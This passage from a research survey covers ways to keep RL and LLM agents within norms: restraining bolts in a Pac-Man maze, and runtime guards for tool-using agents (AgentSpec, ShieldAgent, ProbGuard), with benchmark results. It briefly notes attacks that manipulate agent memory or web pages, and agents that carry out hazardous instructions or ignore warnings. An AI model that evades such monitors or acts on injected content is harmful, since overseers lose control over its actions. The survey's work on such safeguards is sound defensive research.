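Other methods have also taught deep networks comparable norms. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter) first applied the policy fixes described earlier to agents with a table of Q-values. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to deep learning by building the repairs into the network's training. In a conference abstract, Lopez-Miguel describes this as a way to put symbolic rules into a neural policy through learning from demonstrations. The demonstrations are presumably the solver's plans.

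| Method | Norms | Games won (%) | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | vegan | 93 | 869 | 0.009 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | vegan | 89 | 839 | 0.005 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | vegan | 89 | 825 | 0.06 |
| Policy fixes | vegan | 88 | 793 | 0.19 |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | vegetarian | 90 | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | vegetarian | 88 | 963 | 0.024 |
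| OFTEN-DEEPRL | vegetarian | 88 | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | vegetarian | 74 | 900 | 0.05 |

The bolt is clearly ahead on the vegan norm but not on the vegetarian norm. On the latter, DQN scored more than OFTEN-DEEPRL but broke the norm more often, and PPO broke it slightly less often but scored 176 points fewer. Neufeld and colleagues took the figures for the other two methods from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' publication and trained their own networks for more steps. However, each training step takes longer with the other methods because a solver has to plan. The solver also needs an abstract model of the maze, which the bolt doesn't need, and it can't handle a duty such as the hungry norm.

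### What the maze leaves out

No set of norms in these tests has more than three members, and only the hungry norm requires memory of anything for longer than a step. The tests show that the bolt works in a large environment, but not that it works with many norms. Neufeld and colleagues expect their search for penalties to handle larger sets with modestly more trials, and they plan to test this on problems such as driving.

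The labels are always correct, and the ghosts move at random, so the tests include no one who reacts to Pac-Man's actions or is wronged when it breaks a rule. The main results are also averages over 20 policies, whereas a robot sold to a customer would run only one. In the image tests, Pac-Man won 65% of games on average and 86% in the best trial, which suggests that some policies are much worse than others.

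### Agents that act through tools

An agent built on a large language model receives an instruction in ordinary language. The model proposes one step, such as running a program, clicking a button or picking up a mug. Software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one.

The earlier methods are hard to apply to such an agent. Nobody knows the transition probabilities of the web, so a designer can't write the linear program or compute a winning region. The possible actions include every program the model could write, so the designer can't list the safe ones either. And the user usually gets a model that is already trained, so they can't add penalties to its rewards. The user can still check each proposed step before it takes effect, as a post-posed shield or a normative supervisor does.

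Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language for such checks. Each rule has three parts:

| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | an event that makes the program look at the rule | the agent is about to transfer money |
| Check | conditions that must all be true | the recipient is not a family member |
| Enforce | what the program then does | ask the user for confirmation |

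The program can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and let it propose something else. It checks for triggers before each action, after each result, and when the agent is about to finish. The conditions are short Python functions. One, for a household robot, lists things that may get wet, so the robot may pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop.

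These rules can express a fair amount of what the earlier sections required. An exception is written as an extra condition. The merchant's duty to report to the town guard becomes a rule triggered when the merchant tries to finish. If it has entered a dangerous area without reporting, the rule makes it report. But the language has no superiority relation. If two rules apply at once, the program carries out the interventions of both, so whoever writes the rules has to find and resolve any conflicts beforehand.

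### What hand-written rules achieve

For household tasks, Wang and colleagues used SafeAgentBench, a set of hazardous and harmless instructions. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules, it completed none, and its success rate on harmless instructions fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios where a simulated car had broken the law or got stuck, the rules made it comply every time.

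The test on programs gave less clear results. The agent wrote 422 programs in response to 750 risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, totaling 58 programs, the agent hadn't written the faulty code requested. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

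Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk found in the benchmarks. They set aside most of the cases for testing, which guards against rules that fit only the examples. But the perfect score on household hazards doesn't measure how well the rules handle a hazard that nobody has described.

OpenAI's o1, a language model, also wrote a set of rules. Its rules flagged 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the reported recall is 71%, so the rules missed almost three hazards in ten. (The paper elsewhere gives the share of hazards stopped as 95.56%, but that figure appears to be the precision, the share of alarms that were justified.) Some of the rules were too narrow, such as a speed limit for bad weather that applied only in the fast lane. Others were too broad. Given the vague requirement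 not to pour liquids in ways that have unsafe results, the model banned all pouring, including watering plants.

Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with average run times of about 10 seconds for the robot and 25 for the programming agent. Asking the user or the model takes longer.

### Rules extracted from policy documents

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn written policies, such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook, into LTL formulas for organisations that may not want to rewrite them by hand. The model first extracts each policy with its definitions and scope, then translates it. In further rounds, it merges duplicate rules and splits vague ones into rules that a program can check. The final rules are sorted by action, so a proposal to delete data calls up only the rules about deleting data.

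When the protected agent proposes an action, a second agent works out which of the relevant facts are true, by searching the history or asking a model yes-or-no questions. A program then checks each formula. A violated formula doesn't automatically block the action, because each rule r has a weight θ_r. With the facts held fixed, the probability of acting or not acting is

P = (1/Z) exp( Σ θ_r · [1 if rule r is satisfied, 0 if not] )

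where Z makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The guard allows the action if

P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε

with a threshold ε that the user chooses.

Suppose a customer asks an assistant to delete his record, and no manager has approved the deletion. One rule, with weight 2, forbids deletion without a manager's approval. Another, with weight 3, requires deletion when a customer asks for it. Each option satisfies only one rule, so the probabilities are 0.73 for deleting the record and 0.27 for keeping it. The difference is 0.46, so with ε = 0 the guard allows the deletion, even though it has detected that this breaks the first rule. The weights settle conflicts much as the penalties in a restraining bolt do, except that a program learns the weights from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues justify this leniency on the practical grounds that some extracted rules are wrong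 and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms.

They tested the guard on a new benchmark of 960 instructions for web agents, with recorded runs in six environments, including an online shop and a map service. To produce the unsafe runs, the researchers manipulated the agent's memory or web pages. The table gives averages over both kinds of manipulation.

| Guard | Correct verdicts (%) | False alarms (%) | Violated rules identified (%) | Seconds per run |
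|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6 | 7.1 | 31.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8 | 16.6 | 72.0 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guard | 83.1 | 12.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1 | 4.8 | 90.1 | 32.5 |

Asking a model about the whole policy at once gives a tolerable verdict but usually identifies the wrong rules or none, which makes the verdict hard to explain. ShieldAgent is much better at identifying the right rules, but it takes half a minute per run, while AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds.

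Judging recorded runs is easier than changing what an agent does. Chen and colleagues also let the guard comment on each step while a web agent was working. The share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51% on the software platform GitLab and from 68% to 81% on the map service. The average over the six environments rose from 45% to 64%, so more than a third of the tasks that the agent completed still broke a policy. This is probably partly because the guard only gave feedback, which the agent could misread or fail to act on. The figures cover only successful tasks, so they leave out any that the agent failed to finish because of the guard.

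### Predicting violations

Checking only the next step can catch a problem too late, as happened when the normative supervisor let Pac-Man wait beside a forbidden power pellet. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each step away from the kitchen is harmless, but by the time the robot is about to break the rule, it may be too far away to get back. The paper's monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, therefore estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe from now on.

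The method has three steps:

1. Record runs of the agent and describe each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "stove on" and "in the kitchen".
2. Count how often each combination of facts follows each other one, and turn the counts into probabilities.
3. While the agent is working, compute the probability that it never reaches an unsafe state, and intervene if this falls below a threshold θ.

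If n_ij counts the moves from combination i to combination j, n_i is the total number of moves from i, and k_i is the number of combinations that could possibly follow i, the estimated probability is

(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting probability zero just because it never came up in the recordings.

The result is a Markov chain that predicts what the agent usually does, whereas a probabilistic shield calculates the lowest risk the agent could still achieve. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm even when a safe way out exists, if the agent seldom takes it. Someone also has to record new runs whenever the agent's behaviour changes, for instance after its owner switches to another language model.

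For a duty with a deadline, the monitor runs an automaton alongside the chain. The automaton is either idle, waiting with a given number of steps left, or violated. Unlike the merchant's three-state automaton, it tracks the time remaining, but this takes more states, 103 for a deadline of 100 steps.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini. When the monitor raised an alarm, it either halted the robot or added a warning to the model's instructions so that the model could reconsider. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its violation rate without a monitor is no guide to current agents, but the drawbacks of preventing violations are still of interest.

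| Response to an alarm | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs (%) | Completed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

Halting the robot at the strictest threshold prevents nearly all violations, but the robot then completes only one task in ten. A warning at the same threshold leads to fewer violations and more completed tasks than halting at 0.5. The robot can ignore the warning, though, and one run in seven still ended in a violation.

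AgentSpec's rules stopped every household hazard and reduced task completion by only four percentage points, but that reduction comes from tests on instructions chosen to be harmless, where the rules seldom had reason to intervene. The ProbGuard tests count violations and completed tasks in the same set of runs, so caution can prevent more tasks from being completed.

With Apollo, driving software that doesn't use a language model, the monitor warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios. The longest warning was 38.7 seconds, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every test of safe driving, so early warnings are to be expected. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds before the violation. In three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before, which leaves little time to brake.

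In theory, enough recorded runs guarantee with 95% confidence that the method's estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that this takes between 185 and about 1,000 runs for the driving scenarios and between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks, but they used 30 for each. They also note that no number of runs would help if the chosen facts leave out something that affects the future. A monitor whose facts include "stove on" but not how long the robot has been away would give the same estimate after one minute as after nine.
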